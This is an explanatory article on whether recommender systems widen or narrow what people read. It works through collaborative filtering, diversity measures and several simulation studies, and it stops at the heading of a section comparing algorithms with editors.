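# Whether recommender systems diversify what users read

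## What collaborative filtering does and how diversity of reading is measured

A recommender system is software that selects a few items for a particular person from a collection too large for anyone to look through. Newspapers use such systems to suggest articles, streaming services to suggest films and songs, and shops to suggest products. Many of them rely on collaborative filtering, which recommends to a person what people with similar past choices chose. Researchers built the first collaborative filtering systems in the early 1990s to help people cope with too many electronic messages. People disagreed almost immediately about whether these systems would lead readers to things they would never have found or limit them to what they already liked.

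The worry that personalisation narrows reading goes back to an idea that Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), welcomed in his 1995 book *Being Digital*. He imagined software that would go through every newspaper and broadcast and put together a personal summary, a newspaper "printed in an edition of one". In another extract, also in Elon University's collection of early predictions about the internet, he calls this paper "The Daily Me" and guesses that readers might pay more for ten well-chosen pages of the *Boston Globe* than for a hundred. For Sunday afternoons he wanted "The Daily Us", full of things people never knew they were interested in, and he pictured a knob for turning personalisation up or down.

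In *Democracy and the Internet* (2001), the law professor Cass Sunstein used "The Daily Me" as a warning. He argued that in a democracy with a mixed population, people should come across topics and opinions they did not choose in advance, and most citizens should have some experiences in common. He thought free personal choice might not supply either. General newspapers and broadcasters had provided both, because a reader of the city paper would run into a story about Germany and many other people would see the same front page. The services that alarmed Sunstein mostly asked people to say what they wanted. On Zatso.com, for instance, users chose subjects such as sports or crime and got a matching newscast.

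Ten years later, in the 2011 talk *Beware online "filter bubbles"*, the activist Eli Pariser shifted the complaint from people's own choices to the choices software makes for them. Pariser had noticed that conservatives had disappeared from his Facebook feed, and he put this down to his clicking more often on links from liberal friends. He also asked friends to search Google for "Egypt" during the protests there. One friend's first page was full of the protests and another's did not mention them. In an interview with The Marginalian (2011), a website on books and ideas, he defined the filter bubble as "the personal universe of information that you live in online". He was most troubled that people do not decide what enters the bubble and cannot see what stays out. The talk offers little evidence. Two friends' search pages show that results can differ, but not how often they do, or whether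 either friend would have read more widely from an unpersonalised page.

The people who built the early systems hoped they would broaden what users found. *Social Information Filtering* (Shardanand and Maes, 1995) describes Ringo, a music recommender from MIT that people used by e-mail, and counts it as an advantage that the method could suggest items very different in content from anything the user had liked before. *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) describes a filter for Usenet, a worldwide network of discussion groups. In its example, if fans of two American football teams, the Bills and the Cowboys, share one group and a filter sorts it for each reader, a good article by a Bills fan can still reach Cowboys fans, which separate groups would prevent. Resnick and colleagues also recognized the risk that readers might follow only a few like-minded people until the "global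 village" broke into small tribes. They thought some splitting was inevitable, given the volume of news, and cared more about whether the groups would be closed or permeable.

### From ratings to recommendations

GroupLens used what researchers now call user-based collaborative filtering. Suppose Ana has rated four political articles from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). Ben, Cleo and Dev have rated the same four, plus two articles Ana has not opened, one on deep-sea squid and one on coalition talks.

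| Reader | Budget | Border | Strike | Election | Squid | Coalition talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | ? | ? |
| Ben | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Cleo | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Dev | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The filter first calculates how closely each of the other readers agrees with Ana. A common measure is the correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 (opposite tastes) through 0 (no relation) to +1 (the same ups and downs). Each reader's ratings of the four shared articles average 3. Ana's ratings differ from this average by +2, −2, +1 and −1, and Ben's by +2, −1, +1 and −2. Multiplying Ana's difference by Ben's for each article and adding the products gives 9. The squared differences add up to 10 for each reader, so the correlation is 9 divided by the square root of 10 × 10, which is 0.9. The same steps give −0.8 for Cleo and 0 for Dev.

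These correlations become the weights. For each article that Ana has not read, the filter takes every other reader's deviation from his or her own average, multiplies it by that reader's weight, adds the results, divides by the total size of the weights and adds Ana's average back on:

$$\text{predicted score} = \bar r_{\text{Ana}} + \frac{\sum_v w_v\,(r_v - \bar r_v)}{\sum_v |w_v|}$$

Here $w_v$ is the weight of reader $v$, $r_v$ is that reader's rating of the article and $\bar r_v$ is their average rating. The squid article scores 3 + (0.9 × 2 + (−0.8) × (−1) + 0 × 0) / 1.7, or about 4.5. Cleo's dislike raises the score because Cleo's tastes tend to be the opposite of Ana's. The article on the coalition talks scores 3 + (0.9 × 0 + (−0.8) × 1 + 0 × 2) / 1.7, or about 2.5.

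So the filter recommends the squid article to Ana, who has read only politics. The calculation never used the subject of any article, which is why people hope that collaborative filtering will lead readers to new subjects. But it won't always do so. If Ben, Cleo and Dev had also read only politics, the filter would have had only politics to score, since it cannot rate an article that nobody has read. The system's design can also prevent it. Resnick and colleagues kept a separate table of ratings for each discussion group, because two people may agree about technical articles but not about jokes. With that design, Ana's reading about politics could not have led to a recommendation about squid.

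Later systems often work without explicit ratings. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) lists purchases, browsing, search patterns and mouse movements as substitutes. Many systems compare items instead of people. Two films are neighbours if the same viewers tend to rate them alike, so the neighbours of *Saving Private Ryan* might be other war films or other films with Tom Hanks. The simplest form on a news site is a list of what readers of the current article also read, which is the same for everyone who opens the page.

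Matrix factorisation is a form of collaborative filtering that describes each user and each item by a short list of learned numbers, some 20 to 100 of them. One number might turn out to track how serious or escapist a film is, while others have no obvious meaning. In the version with averages that Koren and colleagues give, the predicted rating of item $i$ by user $u$ is

$$\hat r_{ui} = \mu + b_i + b_u + q_i \cdot p_u$$

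where $\mu$ is the average of all ratings, $b_i$ is how far the item usually lies above or below it, $b_u$ is how generous the user is, and $q_i \cdot p_u$ measures the match between the item's numbers and the user's (multiply them pair by pair and add). If the average is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* does 0.5 better than average and Joe marks 0.3 lower than most people, the estimate is 3.9 before the match comes in. The system finds all these values by making its squared errors on known ratings as small as possible, with a penalty on large numbers to stop it fitting accidents in the data. The formula also has a consequence for diversity. A user's generosity is the same for every item and cannot change the order of that user's list. The item term $b_i$ is the same for every user, so it lifts the same well-liked items on everybody's list, and only the match differs from person to person.

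Content-based filtering recommends items whose features resemble those of items the person chose before, without using other people's choices. For the radio service Pandora, trained analysts score each song on hundreds of musical characteristics; for news, the features can be words, topics, the author or the source. This method can recommend an article published a minute ago, which a collaborative filter cannot do because nobody has read it yet. Engineers call this the cold start problem, and it is a serious handicap on news sites, where the articles are new every day. Critics fear that content-based filtering gives people more of the same. In the MIT thesis *Social Information Filtering for Music Recommendation*, Shardanand objected that such filters have no built-in way of exploring by chance.

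Popularity ranking shows everyone the items that all users together choose most. With only ratings to go on, the nearest equivalent is a ranking by average rating, which would also give Ana the coalition talks (average 4.0) ahead of the squid (3.3). To test how much such an average misses, Shardanand and Maes hid a fifth of the ratings of 1,000 Ringo users and tried to predict them on the service's seven-point scale. Predictions based on each artist's average rating were off by 1.3 points on average, against 1.1 for their best collaborative filter. For artists whom people loved or hated, the gap was much wider, at 1.8 against 1.2. The test measured accuracy and provides little evidence about variety, but it shows that a collaborative filter can carry information about individual taste that a popularity list lacks.

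Real systems mix these methods. Möller, Trilling and colleagues (2018), in *Do not blame it on the algorithm*, note that news sites also favor recent items, promote paid content and include some random items, partly so that the system can learn about interests a reader has not yet shown. Bengani, Stray and Thorburn (2023), in *What is Media Diversity and Do Recommender Systems Have It?*, add that most large platforms reorder the finished list for variety. Instagram, for example, tries not to show several posts in a row from one account. Laboratory results about a plain collaborative filter therefore may not apply to the feeds people use.

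### What counts as diverse

The communication scholar Jan van Cuilenburg defined diversity in 1999 as the "heterogeneity of media content in terms of one or more specified characteristics", a wording that Möller and colleagues also use. Whether content counts as diverse therefore depends on which characteristic is specified. Topic diversity is the variety of subjects, source diversity is the variety of outlets or authors, and viewpoint diversity is the variety of opinions on a given subject. Content can easily be diverse in one of these and not another. For example, ten newspapers' reports on the same trial are diverse in source but uniform in topic, and a single newspaper's opinion page may print opposite views of one tax. Pariser's two stories also involve different characteristics, since the Egypt searches differed in topic and the Facebook feed lost a viewpoint.

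Most of the political worry is about diversity of viewpoint, but diversity of topic is far easier to measure. Möller and colleagues compared several recommenders on articles from one Dutch newspaper, *de Volkskrant*. They said they were not studying viewpoints, because a single newspaper offers too narrow a range of them. They found that the recommenders roughly matched the editors for diversity of topic and tone, which neither supports nor refutes Pariser's complaint about Facebook.

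Diversity can be measured within one reader, between readers, or across a whole platform. Within-reader diversity is the variety of items one person sees or reads. Overlap between readers is how much different people see or read the same items or topics. Platform-wide concentration is how much of all users' combined attention goes to a few items or topics. Sunstein's demand for unplanned encounters concerns within-reader diversity and his demand for common experiences concerns overlap, so a system could meet one without meeting the other. The word "homogenisation" is ambiguous because writers use it for both growing overlap and growing concentration.

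Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, classified 144 articles and found the terminology very inconsistent. They treat the filter bubble as an individual-level effect and concentration as a system-level one. They also warn that a loss of diversity across a system does not always mean that attention has become more concentrated.

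Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, go further and turn the distinction into a formula. They place every item at a point on a line of genres. A user's breadth is the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of the items that user consumed, and they average this over all users. The difference between users is the variance of the users' mean positions. Their filter bubble effect is the second quantity divided by the first:

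$$\text{filter bubble effect} = \frac{\text{variance of users' mean positions}}{\text{average variance within users}}$$

The ratio is high when people's mean positions are far apart and each person reads within a narrow range. Unlike a measure of individual breadth alone, it reflects that narrow reading is less of a bubble if everyone reads the same narrow selection. However, someone who reads only from the middle of the line and someone who reads only from its two ends have the same mean position, so the formula counts no difference between them, although they have read nothing in common.

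Diversity can be measured in exposure, which is what the system shows a person, or in consumption, which is what the person opens, reads, plays or buys. Möller and colleagues measured exposure by calculating which articles each recommender would have offered. Anwar and colleagues insisted on measuring consumption, because people do not choose everything a system recommends. A varied list widens exposure but does not change what people read if they always click the same kind of story.

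### Three formulas

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) comes from economics, where it measures how far a few firms dominate a market. It is the sum of the squared shares:

$$\text{HHI} = \sum_{k} s_k^2$$

Here $s_k$ is the share of reading that goes to topic or item $k$. The HHI is 1 if all reading falls on one topic. With four topics, its lowest possible value is 4 × 0.25², or 0.25, when reading is spread evenly. It can measure the lack of diversity within one person's reading or the concentration of everyone's reading across the platform. A person who reads only one article always has an HHI of 1, so a recommender that gets people to read more can seem to diversify their reading unless the comparison holds the number of articles fixed.

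The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, measures how unequally attention falls on the items. With $n$ items in order from least to most read, and $x_i$ readings of the $i$-th item,

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (2i - n - 1)\,x_i}{n \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i}$$

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all items get the same attention and close to 1 when one item out of many gets all of it. Its value depends on which items are counted. If a site has 100 articles and readers divide their attention evenly among four of them, the Gini coefficient is 0.96 across all 100 articles and 0 across the four that were read. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is 0.25 in both cases.

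Both measures treat categories as equally different from one another, so a reader who moves from national to international politics counts as having travelled as far as one who moves from politics to biology. The average pairwise distance avoids this. It needs a distance $d(i,j)$ between any two items and takes the mean over all pairs among the $n$ items on a list:

$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} d(i,j)$$

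If a reader has two articles on politics and two on sport, and the distance is 1 between those subjects and 0 within each, four of the six pairs are mixed, so $D$ is 0.67. If another reader has two articles on national politics and two on international politics, and the distance between those subjects is 0.2, $D$ is only 0.13, although the HHI is 0.5 for both readers. However, $D$ depends on how researchers define the distances. Möller and colleagues used several definitions, including one from a statistical model of 50 topics and one from the tags that editors had attached to the articles.

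The average distance also depends on which pairs of articles are included. Möller and colleagues mainly reported the distance between the current article and each article a recommender would place beside it. Three suggestions can all be far from the current article but close to each other. This distance therefore measures how far recommendations lead from the current article, which is not quite the same as how varied a person's reading becomes.

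### Four readers and two baselines

Suppose four readers of a news site each read four articles. Without recommendations, one reads only politics, one only sport, one only culture and one only science. Each reader's HHI is 1. The pooled HHI for all sixteen readings is 0.25, since each subject gets a quarter of the total.

Now the site installs a recommender. The politics reader reads two politics articles and two sport articles. Each of the others reads two articles on their own subject and two on politics, perhaps because the site has the most data about its politics articles (popularity bias). Every reader's HHI falls to 0.5. But politics now has eight of the sixteen readings, sport has four, and culture and science have two each, so the pooled HHI rises to 0.34 and the Gini coefficient across subjects rises from 0 to 0.31.

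In a third arrangement there is no recommender, and everyone reads one article on each subject from the same front page. The HHI is 0.25 both for each reader and for the pool.

The table adds two columns. For each pair of readers, overlap is the sum, across subjects, of the smaller of their two shares, so 0 means no subjects in common and 1 means an identical mix. The table shows the average over all six pairs. The last column counts articles instead of subjects. It assumes that the solitary readers each find their own four articles, that the recommender sends people to articles others have already read, and that the front page has only four articles.

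| Situation | HHI within each reader | Overlap in subjects | Pooled HHI, by subject | Pooled HHI, by article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided choice | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Recommender | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Shared front page | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The recommender widens everyone's reading compared with unaided choice but narrows it compared with the front page. It concentrates attention on fewer subjects than either alternative. Counted by article, however, the front page concentrates attention most, because everyone reads the same four pieces. The pooled figure by subject can also mislead on its own, because it is 0.25 both when the four readers have nothing in common and when they read exactly the same things.

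The front page does well in this comparison only if people read the stories it shows them. If the politics reader clicks only on politics, the exposure is varied but the HHI of what that person reads is still 1, and the recommender does better than the editors on within-reader diversity. Sunstein assumed that most people who come across unexpected stories will read some of them. The case for editors as a remedy for narrow reading depends on that empirical claim.

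Bengani and colleagues concluded that researchers agree on neither a baseline nor a single best measure of diversity. Studies compare recommenders with editors' choices, popularity rankings, older algorithms or users' unaided choices. Möller and colleagues also used a random selection of the newspaper's articles, which shows how varied the available articles were. A company that tests a new algorithm against its old one learns which is more varied, but not whether its users would read more widely without a recommender.

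Records of past use are not enough on their own to compare filters. Resnick and colleagues explained in 1994 that people who follow one filter read the articles it scored highly and seldom see the rest. Their ratings are therefore a biased sample for judging a rival filter, under which they might have read and liked other articles. The researchers' remedy was to ask everyone in their next trial to read and rate every article in a common set.

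## Why other readers' choices could widen or narrow reading: models and simulations

Collaborative filtering could widen reading because even similar readers differ in what they read. Ben agreed with Ana more than anyone else did, but Ben had read about deep-sea squid and Ana had not. If most people's closest neighbours have a few interests of their own, a filter that recommends what those neighbours read will sometimes suggest a subject the reader has never tried. A content-based filter is less likely to do so because it works from the reader's own past reading.

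The neighbours' unusual interests must also reach the top of the list, which depends on how the filter combines their ratings or choices. Ana's filter averaged ratings, so it could recommend an article because one close neighbour loved it. Many systems count choices instead. Suppose five neighbours each read eight articles about politics and two about a personal interest that none of the others share, such as squid or chess. A political article that three of them opened gets three votes, while no article about a personal interest gets more than one. The filter recommends politics, although all five neighbours read more widely than Ana does. Differences between neighbours therefore lead a reader to new topics only if several neighbours share the same outside interest or the designers give extra weight to rare choices.

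Recommendations could also widen reading by reducing the effort and risk of trying something unfamiliar. Articles, films and songs are what economists call experience goods, meaning that people find out whether they like one only by spending time on it. Someone who knows nothing about marine biology has little reason to spend ten minutes on an article about squid. A recommendation saves them the search and provides some evidence that a person with similar tastes enjoyed the article. In 2006 the writer Chris Anderson expected filters mainly to "help people move from the world they know" (the hits) to the niches they don't.

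The same data on readers' choices could also lead collaborative filtering to narrow what people read. The filter has far more data on articles that many people have opened, which causes popularity bias. When it shows those articles to more people, some of them click, and the new clicks make the articles look even stronger at the next update. Because of this feedback loop, early luck can affect how widely an article is read as much as its merit does.

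The loop also changes which readers the filter treats as similar. Suppose Ana and Ben have each read ten articles, four of them in common. The Jaccard index, a standard measure of overlap, divides the number of items both people chose by the number that at least one of them chose, which gives 4/16, or 0.25. If the filter then offers both of them the same five new articles and they read them all, the index rises to 9/21, or 0.43. The filter will now give Ben's choices more weight in Ana's list, although their tastes have not changed.

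Popularity bias concentrates reading across the platform and increases overlap between readers, but it need not narrow any one person's reading. Someone who reads only about opera gets a broader mix of stories if the filter keeps adding the day's biggest ones. The optimists and pessimists could both be right, since the optimists are mostly describing individual readers and the pessimists' best mechanism applies to readers as a group.

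### A shop with two products

Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, quoted Anderson's prediction and set out to test it. They began with a model small enough to solve on paper. Customers arrive one at a time, and each buys one of two products, white or black. Left alone, every customer buys white with probability $p$. The shop recommends whichever product has sold more so far within a fixed group of similar customers, and chooses at random when sales are level. A customer accepts the recommendation with probability $r$ and otherwise buys what he or she would have bought anyway. White's chance at the next sale is therefore

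$$
\begin{cases}
p(1-r) + r & \text{if white leads} \\
p(1-r) + r/2 & \text{if sales are level} \\
p(1-r) & \text{if white trails}
\end{cases}
$$

If $p = 0.4$ and $r = 0.3$, 70% of customers ignore the recommendation, and 40% of those buy white, which is 28% of all customers. When white is ahead, the other 30% buy it too, so each sale has a 58% chance of being white. A product that gets 58% of sales tends to extend its lead, so white can settle at 58% of the market even though most people prefer black. If white falls behind and stays there, it settles at 28%, and only chance in the early sales determines which of the two happens.

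White, the less popular product, wins about one time in four. From level sales, white takes the lead with probability 0.43. It then wins 58% of sales while ahead, so its chance of never falling back to level is 1 − 0.42/0.58, or 0.28. Black takes the lead with probability 0.57 and then wins 72% of sales, so its chance of never falling back is 1 − 0.28/0.72, or 0.61. The chance of taking the lead and keeping it is therefore 0.43 × 0.28 = 0.12 for white and 0.57 × 0.61 = 0.35 for black. If neither happens, sales return to level and the same odds apply again, so white's overall chance of winning is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.35), or about a quarter.

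With two products, the Gini coefficient is the distance between white's share and one half. It is 0.10 without recommendations, 0.08 if white ends at 58%, and 0.22 if white ends at 28%. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, the average with recommendations is 0.18, so they tend to make this market more concentrated, even though a win for white makes it slightly less so. Fleder and Hosanagar found an average increase for nearly every combination of $p$ and $r$. When customers already lean strongly one way, only one outcome is possible. A product that 90% of people prefer, with a quarter of recommendations accepted, ends at about 93%, because it would win most sales even if it were trailing.

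The model's results depend heavily on the assumption that customers accept 30% of recommendations, whatever the shop recommends. If people accepted mainly suggestions that suited them, early luck would matter less. And since every customer has the same $p$, the model can't show whether one person's choices become more varied.

### Fifty shoppers on a map

To include differences of taste, Fleder and Hosanagar simulated 50 consumers and 50 products as points on a map, where a shorter distance means a better match. At the start, consumers know about many of the mainstream products at the centre and a few products near their own position. In each period, a consumer buys one known product, usually a close one, or buys nothing. A recommendation makes the consumer permanently aware of a product and temporarily more likely to choose it, an effect the researchers call salience.

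The researchers tested two main filters. The plain one finds the customers whose purchases are most like the user's and recommends what that group buys most. The discounting one does the same but gives less weight to products that sell well to everyone, which people in the industry had told them was common practice. The table gives averages over 1,000 runs with a moderate push. It also includes a list of the five best sellers, which they tested as a further alternative.

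| System | Gini coefficient of sales | Products known per person | Different products bought per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 0.72 | 5.98 | 1.67 |
| Plain filter | 0.81 | 6.33 | 1.47 |
| Discounting filter | 0.74 | 6.79 | 1.83 |
| Best-seller list | 0.85 | not given | not given |

Under both filters, people learned about more products while sales became more concentrated. The products new to each person were ones that similar customers were already buying, so many people discovered the same things. A shopper could therefore truthfully report that recommendations had led to new discoveries even as sales concentrated on fewer products.

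The result for purchases is weaker than for awareness. Under the plain filter, people bought fewer different products than before. Only the discounting filter raised both individual variety and concentration, and it raised the Gini coefficient by just 0.02. In 17% of its runs, concentration fell. *Online Monoculture and the End of the Niche* (2009), a post on Tom Slee's website, describes rebuilding the program and adjusting it until every person's experience of diversity rose while the diversity of the whole culture fell. Because the adjustments were meant to bring out that pattern, the exercise shows that it can happen but not that it is typical.

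Small changes in the simulation's set-up reversed the filters' effect on sales concentration. When recommendations only informed people, without giving them an extra push, the discounting filter lowered the Gini coefficient by 1.4%, while the plain filter raised it by the same amount. Compared with the best-seller list, both filters spread sales more evenly. When the simulated consumers strongly disliked repetition, the discounting filter reduced concentration and the plain one still increased it. Fleder and Hosanagar also ran a version without repeat purchases, which is closer to news, since few people read the same article twice. In that version, the plain filter still concentrated sales, but the discounting filter could spread them out.

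### When people do not know what they will like

Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, built their simulation around the risk of trying something unknown. They wanted to explain an earlier finding that film viewers' choices narrowed over time even without recommendations. Each simulated user consumes 20 of 200 items, which are arranged in a circle with similar items next to each other. An item's value to a user has one part that is the same for everyone and one part specific to that user. Users learn an item's value by trying it, and they also learn something about the items nearby.

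A small example with four items arranged in a circle shows how users can get stuck in a genre they don't much like. The user expects 0 from every item, then tries one and finds it is worth 0.5. With a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours, the user now expects 0.25 from each adjacent item and 0.125 from the opposite one, and so chooses an adjacent item. If the first item is instead worth −0.5, the expectations become −0.25 and −0.125, and a user who doesn't mind risk chooses the opposite item. A sufficiently cautious user still chooses an adjacent item, because its value is more predictable.

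The simulated recommender is given the shared part of every item's value and combines it with what the user already believes. Aridor and colleagues compared it with no recommendations and with an "oracle" that has exact information about what each user will enjoy. They ran 100 populations of 100 users for each combination of settings. Without recommendations, each user's successive choices grew closer together on the circle. Recommendations weakened this effect, though less than the oracle did, so each user's choices were more varied. But different users' choices overlapped more (a higher Jaccard index) with recommendations than under either alternative, because everyone received the same information about which items were generally good. If similar items had unrelated values, all three arrangements gave the same variety.

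The simulation's assumptions favor the optimists, because the recommender has accurate information about general quality from the start, which rules out popularity bias and feedback loops. Even so, it made users more alike. The simulation also gives a reason not to treat variety as a benefit in itself. Among users who didn't mind risk and had no recommendations, those with the most varied choices tended to enjoy them least, because disappointment led them to move across the circle.

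### Systems that learn from their own effects

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates the feedback loop. "Algorithmic confounding" is its term for training a system on behaviour that the system has already influenced, which makes it hard to separate what people like from what they were shown. Resnick and colleagues had noticed the same bias in 1994 as a problem for comparing filters, but Chaney and colleagues studied its effect on users.

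At each step, ten new items arrived and each of their 100 simulated users picked one item they had not picked before. The researchers compared popularity ranking, content-based filtering, matrix factorisation and "social filtering", which uses the choices of a person's friends, with random recommendations and with an ideal system that ranks items by their true value to each user. In one version they trained each algorithm once, after 50 steps, and ran the simulation for 50 more. In the other they retrained it at each of the last 90 steps.

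When the algorithms were trained only once, users became slightly more alike and then drifted back. With repeated training, every algorithm except the random one made similar users choose more of the same items than they would have under the ideal system, and the gap grew with each round. This added overlap did not make users better off, and those who lost the most value tended to be those whose choices had moved closest to their neighbours'. When the researchers paired users at random, popularity ranking increased overlap most and content-based filtering least. Matrix factorisation and content-based filtering made users alike to a similar degree, but matrix factorisation distributed consumption more unequally across items.

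On average, these simulated users know 98% of an item's value to them before they choose. They then multiply that known value by a factor that falls with the item's place on the list, so an item in tenth place has to look more than six times as good as the item in first place to be chosen. Recommendations can tell these users almost nothing new. They mainly change which items are easiest to reach, so when the ranking is wrong, it pulls users away from what suits them.

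Chaney and colleagues conclude that training recommenders on choices influenced by earlier recommendations creates a feedback loop that encourages people to consume a narrower range of items. Their measurements don't quite support that, because they did not measure how varied each user's own choices were, and two people whose choices overlap can both read widely. In a preliminary experiment, correcting the training data for the influence of earlier recommendations raised users' satisfaction and reduced overlap, so designers may be able to weaken the loop.

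Lucherini, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *T-RECS*, replicated the main finding. They rebuilt the simulation from its published description, without asking for the original code, and ran 400 trials for each algorithm. Repeated training again made users much more alike than a single training did. The description was ambiguous, and they could not tell, for instance, whether new items stayed in people's lists after their first appearance.

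In *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems*, Noordeh, Levin and colleagues (2020) simulated an extreme case of the feedback loop. They trained a matrix factorisation system on real ratings by 1,000 users of the film site MovieLens. In each round, the system recommended new films, the simulated users watched all of them and gave exactly the ratings the system had predicted, and the researchers retrained the system on the results. They measured diversity as the average distance between films on 1,128 descriptive tags such as "futuristic" and "humorous". It was 6.75 for the films users had rated before the simulation and 6.30 for the system's recommendations after ten rounds.

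The researchers stress that this fall is seven times the statistical uncertainty, which makes it very unlikely to be noise, but it is a fall of only about 7%. The simulated users watched 100 films in each of 40 rounds, which would take someone who sees a film every evening about eleven years. The system supplied their ratings, so the ratings could never contradict it, whereas a real viewer who was sick of war films would stop watching them or rate them lower. The simulation compares users with their own past, so it cannot show whether their choices would have narrowed anyway, as Aridor and colleagues would predict.

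### A pull towards the middle

Anwar and colleagues simulated 1,000 users over 100 rounds. They separate filter bubbles from homogenisation using the ratio of differences between users to breadth within users. Every item has a quality, which counts equally for everyone, and a position on a line of genres. A user's enjoyment is the item's quality minus the distance between its genre and the user's favourite genre. Users have only a rough impression of an item's quality and genre, and the recommender adds a further clue. In three of the systems, that clue comes from past consumption. One counts how many people chose the item, another gives more weight to similar users in that count, and the third combines both.

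All three systems brought users' average positions on the line much closer together than they were without recommendations. Most users like genres near the middle of the line, so items there collect the highest counts, which draw other users to them. People with unusual tastes ended up with a wider mix because they added mainstream items to their own favourites, while people with mainstream tastes ended up with a narrower one. As a result, the average breadth of each person's consumption hardly changed.

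The effect depended heavily on what the system revealed about each item. When Anwar and colleagues had it reveal the exact genre, users stayed closer to their favourites and each person's range shrank. When it revealed exact quality, users moved further from their favourites to reach good items, and their range grew. The researchers then tried a system that scores each item against others in the same genre, so that a much-read opera review could compete with a much-read football report. This widened individual ranges considerably while still making users' choices more alike. The system was not personalised at all, which fits poorly with the idea that variety requires better knowledge of the individual.

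### Seven algorithms and an adjustable habit

Most of these simulations fix how often people follow recommendations. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, varied this rate from 0, where shoppers ignore the recommender, to 1, where they buy only from its list of 20 suggestions. They started from the real Amazon purchases of 2,191 people across 1,561 product categories and simulated 24 months, retraining the algorithm every month. They tested a popularity ranking and six personalised systems. Two of the systems, LightGCN and NeuMF, behaved very differently. LightGCN passes information along a network linking customers to products. NeuMF is a neural-network version of matrix factorisation, and it predicted real purchases best.

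As simulated shoppers followed recommendations more often, each person's purchases became more evenly spread. The Gini coefficient within a person fell by 11% with LightGCN and by 35% with NeuMF. Across the whole shop, concentration rose with nearly every system, by as much as 28% with LightGCN, though it ended roughly unchanged with NeuMF. When shoppers accepted every recommendation, LightGCN raised the average Jaccard index between them, which measures overlap, by 110% because it recommended only the 20 most popular categories. NeuMF lowered the index by 33%, so collaborative filtering does not always make people more alike, at least in simulation.

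The gain in individual variety is less solid than it looks. Barlacchi and colleagues calculated each person's Gini coefficient only over the categories that person had bought. Someone who buys only vitamins has a coefficient of 0, as does someone who buys equally from forty categories, so a lower figure means more even purchases but not necessarily more categories. The researchers conclude that the apparent gain came mostly from repeated purchases of a few popular items. Their model of shopping without recommendations also makes the recommenders look better, since 40% of the options that shoppers consider on their own are things they have bought before and another 40% are best sellers. People who buy very little hardly changed under either system.

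### The assumptions that decide the answer

| Simulation | How users choose | Comparison | Variety within a person | Overlap between people | Platform-wide concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleder and Hosanagar, plain filter | Known products close to their taste, plus a push | No recommendations | Know more, buy fewer | Up | Up |
| Aridor and colleagues | Unsure, learn from similar items | No recommendations | Up | Up | Not measured |
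| Chaney and colleagues | Know their tastes, favour the top of the list | Ideal recommendations | Not measured | Up | Varies by algorithm |
| Noordeh and colleagues | Accept everything | Their own earlier films | Down | Not measured | Not measured |
| Anwar and colleagues | Rough impressions of quality and genre | No recommendations | Little change | Up | Not measured |
| Barlacchi and colleagues | Old favourites and best sellers | Recommendations ignored | More even purchases | Up or down by algorithm | Up for most |

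The simulations differ on whether recommenders broaden each person's choices mainly because they rest on different assumptions about what people choose on their own. If people left alone retreat into familiar things, almost any outside suggestion will broaden their choices, and Aridor and colleagues and Barlacchi and colleagues both simulated users who retreat in this way. The users that Anwar and colleagues simulated don't learn from experience which genres are safe, so they never settle into a narrow range that a recommendation could widen. Only evidence about real readers can show how widely people read without a recommender.

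Models also differ in their assumptions about why people follow recommendations. People may learn something from them, or they may simply take whatever is at the top of the page. Learning favours variety and a better match between people and items, while taking the top item lets the system's mistakes reinforce themselves. Fleder and Hosanagar could turn their discounting filter from slightly diversifying to slightly concentrating just by making people more likely to choose an item because it was recommended. Real recommendations presumably work in both ways, in proportions that no simulation can determine.

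People also differ in how much they want to explore. In *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) simulated 200 film viewers using a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, instead of the usual formula for choice. They based the viewers' tastes on summaries of real viewing histories. In one run they instructed the simulated viewers to seek out films beyond their tastes, and in another to rely on the recommender. Over eight rounds, recommendations became less varied for viewers who relied on the recommender. For those who explored, recommendations became more varied under three of the four systems shown, including matrix factorisation. The same algorithm could narrow or widen what the simulated viewers saw, depending on how they behaved.

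One result in that experiment is a reason for caution. Feng and colleagues divide the variety that exploring viewers see by the variety that passive viewers see, and purely random recommendations scored 1.35. The ratio ought to be about 1, because a random system ignores what people do. The most likely explanation is that the researchers also made the exploring viewers more active, so they looked through more pages and came across more genres. The simulated viewers also rated films more generously than real ones, giving four or five stars to 78% of films, against about 58% for real MovieLens users, and almost never giving one star.

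The results are also hard to combine. Lucherini and colleagues surveyed 15 simulations of recommenders and related systems, most of which ran on their own software, and found very little consistency in what the researchers measured. Pappalardo and colleagues add that simulations are poor at revealing unexpected outcomes, since their results come from the rules the researchers wrote. Simulations are good at holding everything else constant and showing that a proposed mechanism is at least coherent. In several of them, each person's choices can become more varied while different people's choices become more alike.

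These simulations do not directly test the political worry. Their items are points on a map, product categories or films with tags, and none represents a political position. The supply of items does not respond to the audience either, although real writers and film-makers can change what they produce when they see what gets recommended. Several of the simulations include a popularity ranking, but none includes a page chosen by editors, the alternative Sunstein had in mind.

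## What algorithms select compared with what editors select

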